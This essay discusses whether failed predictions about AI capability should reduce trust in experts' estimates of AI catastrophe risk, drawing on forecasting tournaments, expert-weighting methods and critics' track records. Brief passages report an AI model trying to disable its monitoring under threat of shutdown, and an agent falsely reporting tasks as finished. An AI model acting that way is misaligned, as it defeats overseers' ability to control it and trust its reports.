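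People who build AI systems don't agree about the risk either. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of AI researchers in which the median answer for the chance of extinction or extreme loss of power was 10 percent. A quarter said 1 percent or less, and another quarter said 25 percent or more. He points out that a layperson can usually trust a consensus of experts, but experts have not reached one on AI risk.

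Even people with wide knowledge may be unable to estimate the probability of extinction by AI reliably. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in October 2026, that nobody's estimate rests on a validated method. They don't object to numerical forecasts in general. If they are right, nobody is an expert on this probability in Ballantyne's sense, because nobody has enough evidence to estimate it reliably. Specialists can still be experts on parts of the question, and they are better placed than outsiders to know what evidence is missing.

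Cognitive scientists who dismiss the risk are therefore mostly speaking as outsiders, and their opinions deserved limited weight before any of their predictions failed. In the earlier example, a dismissal moved the listener's estimate by 25 points multiplied by her trust in the speaker. If her trust in an outsider is only 0.2, his dismissal moves her estimate by five points, and she takes back only those five points if she later stops trusting him altogether. People who say that Pinker's errors about language models have destroyed his authority on extinction are assuming that he had a good deal of it before.

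### Neighbours and squatters

The philosopher Jamie Watson thinks Ballantyne is too suspicious of experts who cross into other fields. He argues that fields overlap and that some lie inside others. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant, and the blood specialist in charge of the patient rejects this because the patient is too poorly nourished. The blood specialist can do so without being an expert on cancer, because the two doctors treat the same patients and each knows enough about the other's work to recognise certain mistakes. In Watson's view, experts can speak with authority in a neighbouring field to the extent that the problem calls for knowledge the two fields share.

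This suggests judging a skeptic's claims one at a time. The question of whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate is close to psychology, so Pinker's view on it deserves a hearing as one from a neighbouring field. Cognitive psychology has little to do with how wars are won, so Marcus's training adds little support to his complaint that people who expect doom know nothing about war.

We can use the same test to decide which claims a failed prediction should make us doubt. If a psychologist was wrong about whether language models could learn to reason, we should be more doubtful when she says that no machine could plan a long deception. Her mistake gives us no new reason to doubt her claim that hospitals would notice an epidemic quickly, though we may never have had much reason to trust her on that subject.

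Noah Smith, who writes about economics, objects to the borders drawn between fields. In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who gets to decide that someone is a trespasser. Ballantyne names the biologist Richard Dawkins as an apparent trespasser on religion, but Smith replies that religion had by then been Dawkins's main subject for at least ten years, and asks why philosophers of religion should decide whether he belongs. Pinker is a comparable case, since he published a long history of violence and war in 2011 and so has some background in at least one field that bears on catastrophe.

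Smith also warns of what he calls epistemic squatting, in which people without the expertise they claim certify one another as experts and keep everyone else out. He accuses string theorists of this because they repeatedly promised tests of their theory that never came. A skeptic could make the same accusation against people who study human extinction from AI. Smith observes that chemists can prove their expertise by doing useful things that cranks can't, but there is no comparable way to prove expertise about an event that has never occurred.

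Smith's examples of outsiders who improved a field are less persuasive. The writer Zeynep Tufekci was right about masks early in the Covid pandemic when health authorities were wrong, but Smith chose her because she was right. He admits that many outsiders spread nonsense about the virus, and he doesn't estimate how often outsiders are right.

He also cites a study in which business professors asked roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more original ideas about the other groups' gear than about its own. An original idea may not work, though, so someone still has to test it. Likewise, people who worry about AI should listen when a psychologist points out a gap in their argument, because they can check whether the gap is there. But finding a gap doesn't by itself make her estimate of the risk more reliable.

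### How well forecasters predicted AI progress

Forecasting data give some idea of how closely skill at judging capability and skill at judging risk go together in practice, which arguments about fields of expertise can't establish. The data also provide the comparison needed to judge a skeptic's record.

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest to predict how well AI would do on two difficult tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. The contestants included superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, not for expertise in a subject. Everyone's forecasts were too low, and the forecasters had thought such high MATH scores very unlikely. They guessed too low again in a follow-up contest.

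Published reviews disagree about who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the superforecasters did, because they still underestimated progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts did worse than the forecasters.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that people were still underestimating progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Many readers dismissed Todd's own March 2025 article as hype, but he now thinks its figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

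A survey at the end of 2024 produced better forecasts for the coming year. Most of its 421 respondents were followers of the AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Epoch AI reports that their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five technical tests, 7 points too high on a programming test, 13 points too low on a test of using a computer, and 20 points too low on a computer security test.

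OpenAI grades its models' potential for harm from low to critical, and the survey also asked the same people how likely particular grades were to rise in 2025. Their median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for the ability to act without supervision, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three grades rose, which gives these forecasts an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent each time. So people who were fairly good at forecasting test scores did no better than chance at forecasting OpenAI's assessment of the danger.

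That is some evidence that the skills are separate, but it comes from only three questions. OpenAI also assigns the grades itself, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. Some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to admit that its models had become more dangerous.

These results make the skeptics' errors look more ordinary. Pinker and Marcus may still have underestimated progress more than most people did, but nobody has scored them on the same questions.

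### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest relevant study is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom specialized in particular threats, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Participants answered 172 questions about the near and distant future, and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

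The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and of human extinction at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. This is another reason to expect the two skills to differ. A forecaster can learn from finding out whether she predicted next year's test scores correctly, but nobody can practise predicting human extinction this way.

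By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress. One measure was QuALITY, which tests whether a model understands long passages of text. Another was whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by July 2025.

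| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. If we treat each group as one forecaster, the result on any one question favours the experts by only between two and four to one. The same rapid progress produced all four results, so it would be fairer to count them as something closer to a single surprise. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to one, which greatly overstates the evidence in the experts' favour.

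Despite their low opinion of AI, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) apart, a difference small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the middle participant. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that existing trends would continue.

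The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each person's short-run accuracy with their views on the chance of disaster by 2100. Good short-run judges did not tend to share a view of long-run risk that others might reasonably follow. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose assessments of long-term risk are most credible.

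The near-zero correlation between short-run forecasting accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk is the best direct evidence against using failed predictions to judge someone's opinion of AI risk, but it doesn't establish that judging capability and judging risk are separate skills. To learn whether two skills go together, we need to know how well people did at both. The institute had scores for short-run forecasts but only beliefs about long-run risk, because nobody knows yet whose estimates were right. If the true risk is high, the accurate forecasters who said so will turn out to be good judges of risk, while the equally accurate ones who dismissed it will not. That would be evidence for separate skills, but we can't tell from today's correlation whether it will happen.

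The participants were also too similar in ability for a strong test. Height might have little connection to success among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, a link between accuracy and judgment of risk might show up in the general population but not among people chosen for their ability. The tournament included few cognitive scientists, so it provides little evidence about them. The accuracy score covers forecasts about renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons as well as AI, but only the AI forecasts resemble the ones that Pinker and Marcus got wrong.

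### Why the groups and the individuals seem to disagree

As a group, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did and also gave lower estimates of AI risk, though individual scores do not show this pattern. Anyone who thinks the skeptics' errors are relevant could cite the group result as a larger-scale example of the same combination.

Other results from the tournament suggest an explanation. Both groups expected too much of climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer to the truth. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. The superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million.

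The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI. This helped their accuracy on climate technology and hurt it on AI, which could explain why their overall accuracy matched the experts'.

A combined score can hide this. For example, a forecasting test might have ten questions about AI, where rapid change occurred every time, and ten about energy, where it never did. A cautious forecaster gives rapid change a 10 percent chance on all twenty questions, and a bold one gives it 90 percent. The cautious forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 on each AI question and 0.01 on each energy question, and the bold forecaster's scores are the reverse, so both average 0.41. If the cautious forecaster also thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely and the bold one thinks it is likely, their equal scores will make accuracy look unrelated to beliefs about AI risk, even though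 the bold forecaster was right about AI every time and the cautious one was always wrong.

Expecting little change could therefore plausibly lead someone both to underestimate AI and to give a low estimate of its risk. The habit is usually a good one, as shown by the success of the formula that assumed no change, but it fails when a subject starts to change quickly. A forecaster who has made this mistake about AI's capabilities should check whether she is making it again about the risk.

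The gap between the groups may also come partly from different assumptions about capability. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the median superforecaster saw only a 3.75 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone who believes this, and thinks a catastrophe would require such AI, can't consistently put the risk of one by 2070 above 3.75 percent. Like Anna's low estimate, that limit no longer holds if the forecaster comes to think such AI is likely.

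Still, comparing the two groups provides weak evidence, because they differed in many other ways. Some experts had probably chosen to study AI risk because it frightened them. Participants who gave high estimates for one kind of risk also tended to give high estimates for others, so the experts' greater fear of AI may partly reflect general pessimism.

People who know a lot about AI can also give low estimates of its risk. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* put the experts' estimate of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These experts had watched four years of surprising progress, so their low figures are unlikely to come from ignorance of what the models can do.

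### Testing experts on the right questions

Other fields have had to decide how much weight to give experts' answers to one question based on their past accuracy on another. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, devised the Classical Model, a widely used procedure for combining experts' opinions when there isn't enough data to answer a question directly. Experts answer both the target questions, which the organisers want answered, and test questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will know before the study ends. How well experts do on the test questions determines how much their opinions count on the target questions.

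*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* describes one such study. The target questions were about how food prices would change after Britain left the European Union, and the test questions were about past changes in food prices. For each target question, the experts gave the lowest and highest figures they found plausible and a best estimate.

The method scores experts on whether their ranges contain the true value as often as they should, and on how narrow those ranges are. If an expert gives twenty ranges and is 90 percent sure of each, about eighteen should contain the true value. If only ten do, she is overconfident. The method also rewards narrow ranges because she could otherwise pass the first test with uselessly wide ones, such as saying that bread will become somewhere between 90 percent cheaper and ten times as expensive. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert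 Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study of foodborne diseases, explains that the second score changes slowly by design, so experts gain only modestly from large changes in their ranges.

*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* specifies that the test questions must be closely related to the target questions. A person's score depends on the knowledge and habits she used to earn it, so it is useful only for questions that require the same knowledge and habits. An economist who predicts past food prices well probably understands harvests, exchange rates and supermarkets, which will also affect future prices. Testing her on football results instead would show whether she is overconfident in general, but not whether she understands food prices.

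A further check is to test the weights on questions that weren't used to set them, because experts can do well on a handful of questions by luck, which makes the weights look better than they are. Eggstaff and colleagues did this with 62 studies. They split each study's test questions into two parts in every possible way, set the weights using one part and tested them on the other, then compared the results with weighting every expert equally. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* presents the results as clear support for weighting experts by performance. Its writers were not neutral, since they were replying to critics and had used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level.

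Even if we accept their verdict, Eggstaff's test covers only part of the problem. The questions used to check the weights came from the same studies as the questions used to set them, so the two sets were about as similar as they could be. The test shows that accuracy on some past food prices carries over to others, but not how quickly the advantage fades as the questions become less similar.

The same uncertainty applies to AI programs that make forecasts. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that these programs now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Changing the form of the question reduced their accuracy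 even when the subject was the same.

By Cooke's standard, the trophy question is a good test for someone who predicts what language models will be able to do in 2028, but a poor one for someone who predicts whether a pathogen designed with AI would kill a billion people. If a skeptic combines both predictions into one estimate of risk, her record on language models should reduce the weight given to the first prediction and hardly affect the weight given to the second.

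Better test questions for catastrophe are hard to find. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a subject where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for the final outcome are elusive. The tournament will supply a few better questions by 2030, when its next set is due to resolve. One question in that set is again about capability: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1 percent likely and experts 9 percent. Others are how many international health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people and whether nuclear weapons will cause significant casualties. These test knowledge closer to what a judgment about catastrophe requires.

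## How the people who warn of catastrophe fare under the same test

In each of Cooke's studies, all the experts answer the same test questions, because one expert's score is useful only when the organisers can compare it with the others'. Critics of AI skeptics list what Pinker or Marcus got wrong and conclude that we should trust him less, usually without checking how often the people we would trust instead have been wrong.

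Suppose a listener who knows nothing about AI averages two opinions. A skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and a worried researcher puts it at 21 percent, so she arrives at 11 percent. She then learns of the skeptic's failed predictions and gives his opinion 30 percent less weight, which raises her estimate to nearly 13 percent. If the researcher's record justifies the same reduction, her estimate returns to 11 percent. If it justifies a 50 percent reduction, her estimate falls to about 9 percent, below where she started. How much the skeptic's errors should change her estimate therefore depends partly on the researcher's errors.

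### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky has probably done more than anyone except Bostrom to make people worry about AI. In 2022 he began saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. That June, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that many people were giving this opinion too much weight, and listed earlier predictions Yudkowsky had made with great confidence.

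Garfinkel considers two of Yudkowsky's predictions fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010, and he thought it would wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who would discover deep insights and, with little computing power, write an AI that could reprogram itself and soon take over the world. AI has since advanced by using enormous amounts of data and computing power, which Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of underrating. Hanson did not foresee today's systems either, and in the same debate he praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

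From these and other examples, Garfinkel concluded that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to anyone else who is intelligent and has thought about it for a long time. He still put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) at a few percent, which he called extremely high.

People use the same reasoning against Pinker, but Garfinkel connects the old mistakes to the current opinion more closely than Alexander does. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his AI forecast, since in both he expected a new technology to kill everyone soon. Pinker's doubts about whether GPT-3 could count trophies have much less in common with his opinion about extinction.

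### Replies to Garfinkel

Garfinkel admitted that he had cherry-picked his examples and that a full list would make Yudkowsky look better. He later added that he had used the first examples that came to mind and had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky. His list therefore can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong, just as Alexander's quotations can't show how often Pinker is.

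One objection was that Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is no more relevant than a silly essay someone wrote at school. Garfinkel answered that few 20-year-olds conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone, then found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. He has a point, but the forecast was already 23 years old when he brought it up, and people change. Anyone who excuses Yudkowsky for that reason should also take into account that Pinker has reportedly admitted underestimating the models. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2003 work in general terms but, as far as Garfinkel knew, had never publicly acknowledged these particular forecasting errors.

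An AI safety researcher who commented on the post made a more serious objection. He argued that anyone who does original work on a new subject will have a mixed record. Most people with clean records have them because they never made a bold claim, so a listener who counts only errors will trust people who repeat what everyone else thinks. If this excuses Yudkowsky, it also partly excuses Marcus, who has published far more checkable claims than most of his critics.

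The same researcher thought listeners should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his view of the world seriously. If he is 90 percent sure of something and a listener thinks he is usually twice as confident as he should be, she can treat his figure as 45 percent. If the things a skeptic calls 10 percent likely happen 30 percent of the time, she can treat his 10 percent as 30. But nobody can work out the right correction for estimates of extinction, because there are no past cases to compare them with.

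Garfinkel replied that an original thinker may not give reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent. Another commenter gave the example of a charity deciding whether to fund pandemic prevention. If AI were 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would save humanity in only one future in 10,000, so the charity would have little reason to fund it. If the chance were below 50 percent, prevention would keep more than half the value it would have in a world without dangerous AI.

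Some commenters advised simply reading the arguments. Garfinkel agreed that people should, but pointed out that newcomers to a subject reasonably rely on other people's judgment as well. Yudkowsky himself has often warned against deferring too much to anyone.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton compared radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has already run over the edge of a cliff. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would outperform them within five years, according to Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*.

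Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, and *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that demand for them is growing fast. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) cites a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

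Hinton's claim about AI in radiology has held up better than his career advice. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist, told Xataka that AI now reads emergency chest and musculoskeletal scans about as well as an ordinary radiologist, though worse than a specialist in those scans. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026) reports that Hinton calls his forecast "way early" but still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

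Hinton explained his mistake in a June 2026 interview, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length. When AI made scans cheaper to interpret, hospitals did more of them. He had also based his idea of the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a job only interpreting scans, whereas most radiologists do other work too.

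This mistake is relevant to Hinton's warnings. He understands neural networks as well as anyone, but he went wrong when he inferred what would happen in hospitals, which he knew little about, from what a machine could do. To estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, he has to make a similar inference about how governments, armies and laboratories would respond to what AI can do. He has regained some trust by admitting that he didn't know enough about radiologists, and listeners can ask how much he knows about these other institutions.

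The Townhall columnist asks what Hinton's mistake implies about the politicians and activists who want to restrict AI. This is Alexander's argument against Pinker with the sides reversed, and it has the same weakness, because we can learn little about other people's views on regulation from a mistake about radiology. The columnist also predicts that AI will mainly make people more productive, but gives no reason to think this forecast is more reliable than Hinton's.

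### The grading of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025, gave critics much more to check, including figures for computing power, revenue and test scores. Early the next year, the authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, graded the forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65 percent of the forecast speed.

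At 65 percent of the predicted speed, events that the authors expected to take one year take about eighteen months. One of their worst misses was on a programming test, where they expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. They predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. Most of their descriptions of how people would use AI were accurate, though they admitted that some had been easy to get right.

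Like Marcus, the authors graded their own predictions, but they chose a method that made them look worse. A simple average of their fifteen numerical ones would have put progress at 75 percent of the forecast speed. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, so they averaged the categories instead to keep that one subject from dominating the result.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was advancing 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this speed-up had come five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even the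 most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. They had overestimated progress in 2025, but this time they underestimated it, as AI forecasters usually do.

They may not have been wrong the second time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google suggesting that the tasks AI can complete in real research are much shorter than *AI 2027* forecast, and that the gap is growing.

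The authors also revise their forecasts often. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* why Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he had moved it to November 2027. People should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but a scorer has to judge each forecast as it stood on the day it was made, or the authors could claim credit for whichever turned out best. The original authors called 2027 their most likely year but thought a later date more likely than not, so a quiet 2027 would be weak evidence against them. It would be stronger evidence against their November 2026 forecasts, in which all of them expect fully automated AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

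### Have doomsayers always been wrong?

*Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) applies the test to people who predicted other disasters. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, because of nuclear war. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. S. Dillon Ripley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, expected 75 percent of animal species to be extinct by 2000. In 2002 the geologist Colin Campbell predicted that oil production would peak around 2022, leading to war, starvation and possibly human extinction. Bailey infers that we should treat fears about AI with some skepticism.

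He chose these warnings because they failed, so they don't show how often warnings fail. A fair sample would include warnings that came true and reassurances that proved false. Russell also gave humanity a one-in-four chance of surviving, so our survival makes him look like a poor forecaster but doesn't prove him wrong.

Any list of past predictions of human extinction will contain only failures, however dangerous the past was, because a correct one would have left nobody to read the list. This doesn't excuse Ehrlich or Ripley, because people would have survived to confirm a famine or the loss of most animal species. Their failures are some evidence that prominent people exaggerate coming disasters, so a listener could reasonably start out a little more doubtful of any new warning. But their predictions weren't about AI, so the listener should soon give more weight to evidence about AI itself.

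People who fear AI reply that few of them predicted a catastrophe by a date that has since passed. The open letter of March 2023, which Bailey criticizes, asked companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but it did not predict what would happen if they refused. People can call for a precaution without expecting harm soon. Yudkowsky did forecast a catastrophe by a date that has passed, but it concerned nanotechnology, not AI.

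The reply is a good answer to the charge of crying wolf, but it doesn't give anyone a good record, since people who never name a date can't get one wrong. The same is true of Marcus's undated comparison of OpenAI with WeWork.

### What survivors can score

Both sides have made forecasts about AI capabilities that failed within a year. Forecasts of extinction are different because nobody would survive to see one come true. The record that survivors see can therefore only count against people who warn of extinction and in favor of people who dismiss the risk. Suppose AI had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in any given year, and a man predicted every January that it would not happen that year. After ten years, there would be about a 60 percent chance that he had been right every time and a 40 percent chance that nobody was alive to see that he had been wrong.

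Unless a catastrophe kills everyone, people can check the forecasts of both those who warn of it and those who doubt it. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that this date is unusually early even among people who fear AI. If neither happens by May 2027, a listener who had trusted him and a complete skeptic equally should favour the skeptic by about 53 to 47 if he meant 10 percent, or about 59 to 41 if he meant 30 percent. Christiano's forecast would be easier to score if he gave a number.

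Even a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* is much easier to check on capability than on danger. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that the authors can score test results and revenue precisely, but can't tell whether a model shares its makers' aims until something goes badly wrong. Their one prediction about bad behaviour was that no AI in public use in 2025 would misbehave unprompted as strikingly as some had in 2023 and 2024. That July, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a possible counterexample because users had only partly prompted it. If it counts, people known for their alarm about AI were too optimistic about its safety.

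### Applying one standard

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi writes that past predictive failures are unimportant and that what matters is what happens next. This is true for readers who can judge METR's evidence themselves, but others have to choose whom to believe, and for that they need to know who has been right before. Zvi also judges people's records in the same post, when he tells those who changed their forecasts after METR's report that they should have done so months earlier.

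Even-handed readers would look for the causes of both sides' errors in the same way.

| Who | What they expected | Probable cause of the error | What it should make us doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Larger models would keep failing simple problems | His theory of intelligence | His view of how capable AI will become |
| Yudkowsky | Nanotechnology by 2010, and extinction by default | Overconfidence in dramatic forecasts | His near-certainty that AI will kill everyone |
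| Hinton | AI better than radiologists within five years | Too little knowledge of the work | His view of how capable AI would affect the world |
| *AI 2027*'s authors | Faster progress in 2025 | Too much faith in rapid trends | Their dates |

The causes of these errors are partly guesswork, particularly for Pinker and *AI 2027*. None of the errors affects a whole opinion about risk. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to doubt that doom is 99 percent likely, but only a weak reason to think it is less than 5 percent likely.

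The same scoring rules should also apply to both sides. In *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum graded the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, was clearly wrong. The grader also stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later. Anyone who wants to use Pinker's record against him could grade his predictions and Yudkowsky's in the same way, with equal allowance for old statements and for mistakes either man has admitted.

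We should trust someone who has made no checkable predictions as much as we would any other informed person whose record we don't know. Trusting such people more than Marcus or Yudkowsky because they have no failed predictions would reward them for keeping quiet.

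## Critics who doubt the systems and still warn of harm

Marcus thinks language models are much less capable than their makers claim, and in September 2026 he called for a public boycott of them on the grounds that they are dangerous. These positions are compatible because a machine doesn't have to be very capable to do much damage. A bridge that is weaker than its engineers claim is dangerous because of that weakness, as long as people keep driving over it.

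### The argument from unreliability

The harm comes from trusting a language model more than its competence deserves. People give it a real task because it usually does such tasks well, but sooner or later it fails in a way they didn't expect, and nobody notices in time to prevent damage.

In his call for a boycott, Marcus argues that the machines are too unreliable, not "too smart", and that people are rapidly giving them too much power to affect the world. He says they are often spectacularly right but at other times, unpredictably, "bafflingly wrong". The unpredictability matters because people can work around a fault they know about. If a calculator always failed on numbers above a million, an accountant would do those sums another way, but someone using a language model can't tell in advance which answers to check.

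Fluent writing makes the problem worse. In *AI addicts won't make better workers*, Bhide compares chatbot users to the people in Stanley Milgram's experiments, who obeyed orders to give strangers what they believed were electric shocks. He thinks users follow confident answers by reflex, even when a small change to a laptop has made the chatbot's battery-replacement instructions useless. He gives no figures on how often this happens, but some individual cases have been serious. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them", which looked like a normal sentence and which the police believed.

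Better systems don't always reduce this kind of harm. Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft 10,000 patient letters a year. At first, 10 percent of the drafts contain a serious mistake, but the staff distrust the model and catch 95 percent of the mistakes, so 50 bad letters go out. A better model makes serious mistakes in only 2 percent of drafts, but the staff relax and catch only half of the mistakes, so 100 bad letters go out.

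A system can also be too unreliable to do much harm. In UnHerd's *Moltbook won't save you* (2026), Marcus recalls AutoGPT, an agent from 2023. It got stuck in loops, reported tasks as finished when they weren't, and cost a lot to run, so people gave up on it within weeks. OpenClaw, an agent that became popular in early 2026, was useful enough for people to give it their passwords and access to their databases, and Marcus expected it to make the same kinds of mistakes.

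The argument that language models are harmful because they are unreliable requires them to be good enough for people to rely on. A skeptic who says they are useless weakens their own warning, because people tend to stop using tools that don't help them.

### Newton and Marcus

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton accused skeptics of giving people false reassurance. His Platformer essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, divides critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is "real and dangerous". Newton says the first group believes that language models only make predictions, that larger models are bringing smaller gains, that these limits are permanent, and that AI companies will probably never recover their investment. Someone who believes all this has little reason to worry about superintelligence.

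Newton replied that 300 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and that GPT-4 had correctly answered the questions Marcus had used to expose flaws in GPT-2 and GPT-3. He accused skeptics of focusing on what AI does worst while its developers kept improving what it can do at its best.

He gave two main pieces of evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous. Amazon's head of security had told the *Wall Street Journal* that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million to 750 million a day over six or seven months. In tests of OpenAI's o1, the model tried to disable its monitoring 5 percent of the time when it was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. Newton thought the test results were probably no reason to panic, since OpenAI had left the model free to be devious.

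Marcus could have used the Amazon figure himself, because sending hundreds of millions of attacks takes speed more than intelligence. The o1 result is better evidence for Newton because it concerns what a model does when its goal conflicts with its supervisors' wishes, something we can't learn from lists of silly mistakes.

The next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called Newton's two camps a false dichotomy. An AI that cannot tell what is true can still produce propaganda and deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), and an army might let an AI that hallucinates choose its targets. He also denied believing that language models would soon disappear. He had always said that artificial general intelligence would come, though not soon.

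He would bet a lot that the returns on larger language models were diminishing, meaning that each addition of data and computing power improved them less than the last, but he wouldn't "bet the entire species on it". If there was even a 5 percent chance that he was wrong, he wrote, people should start preparing immediately. He wanted a global treaty, and thought such treaties tend to take a decade.

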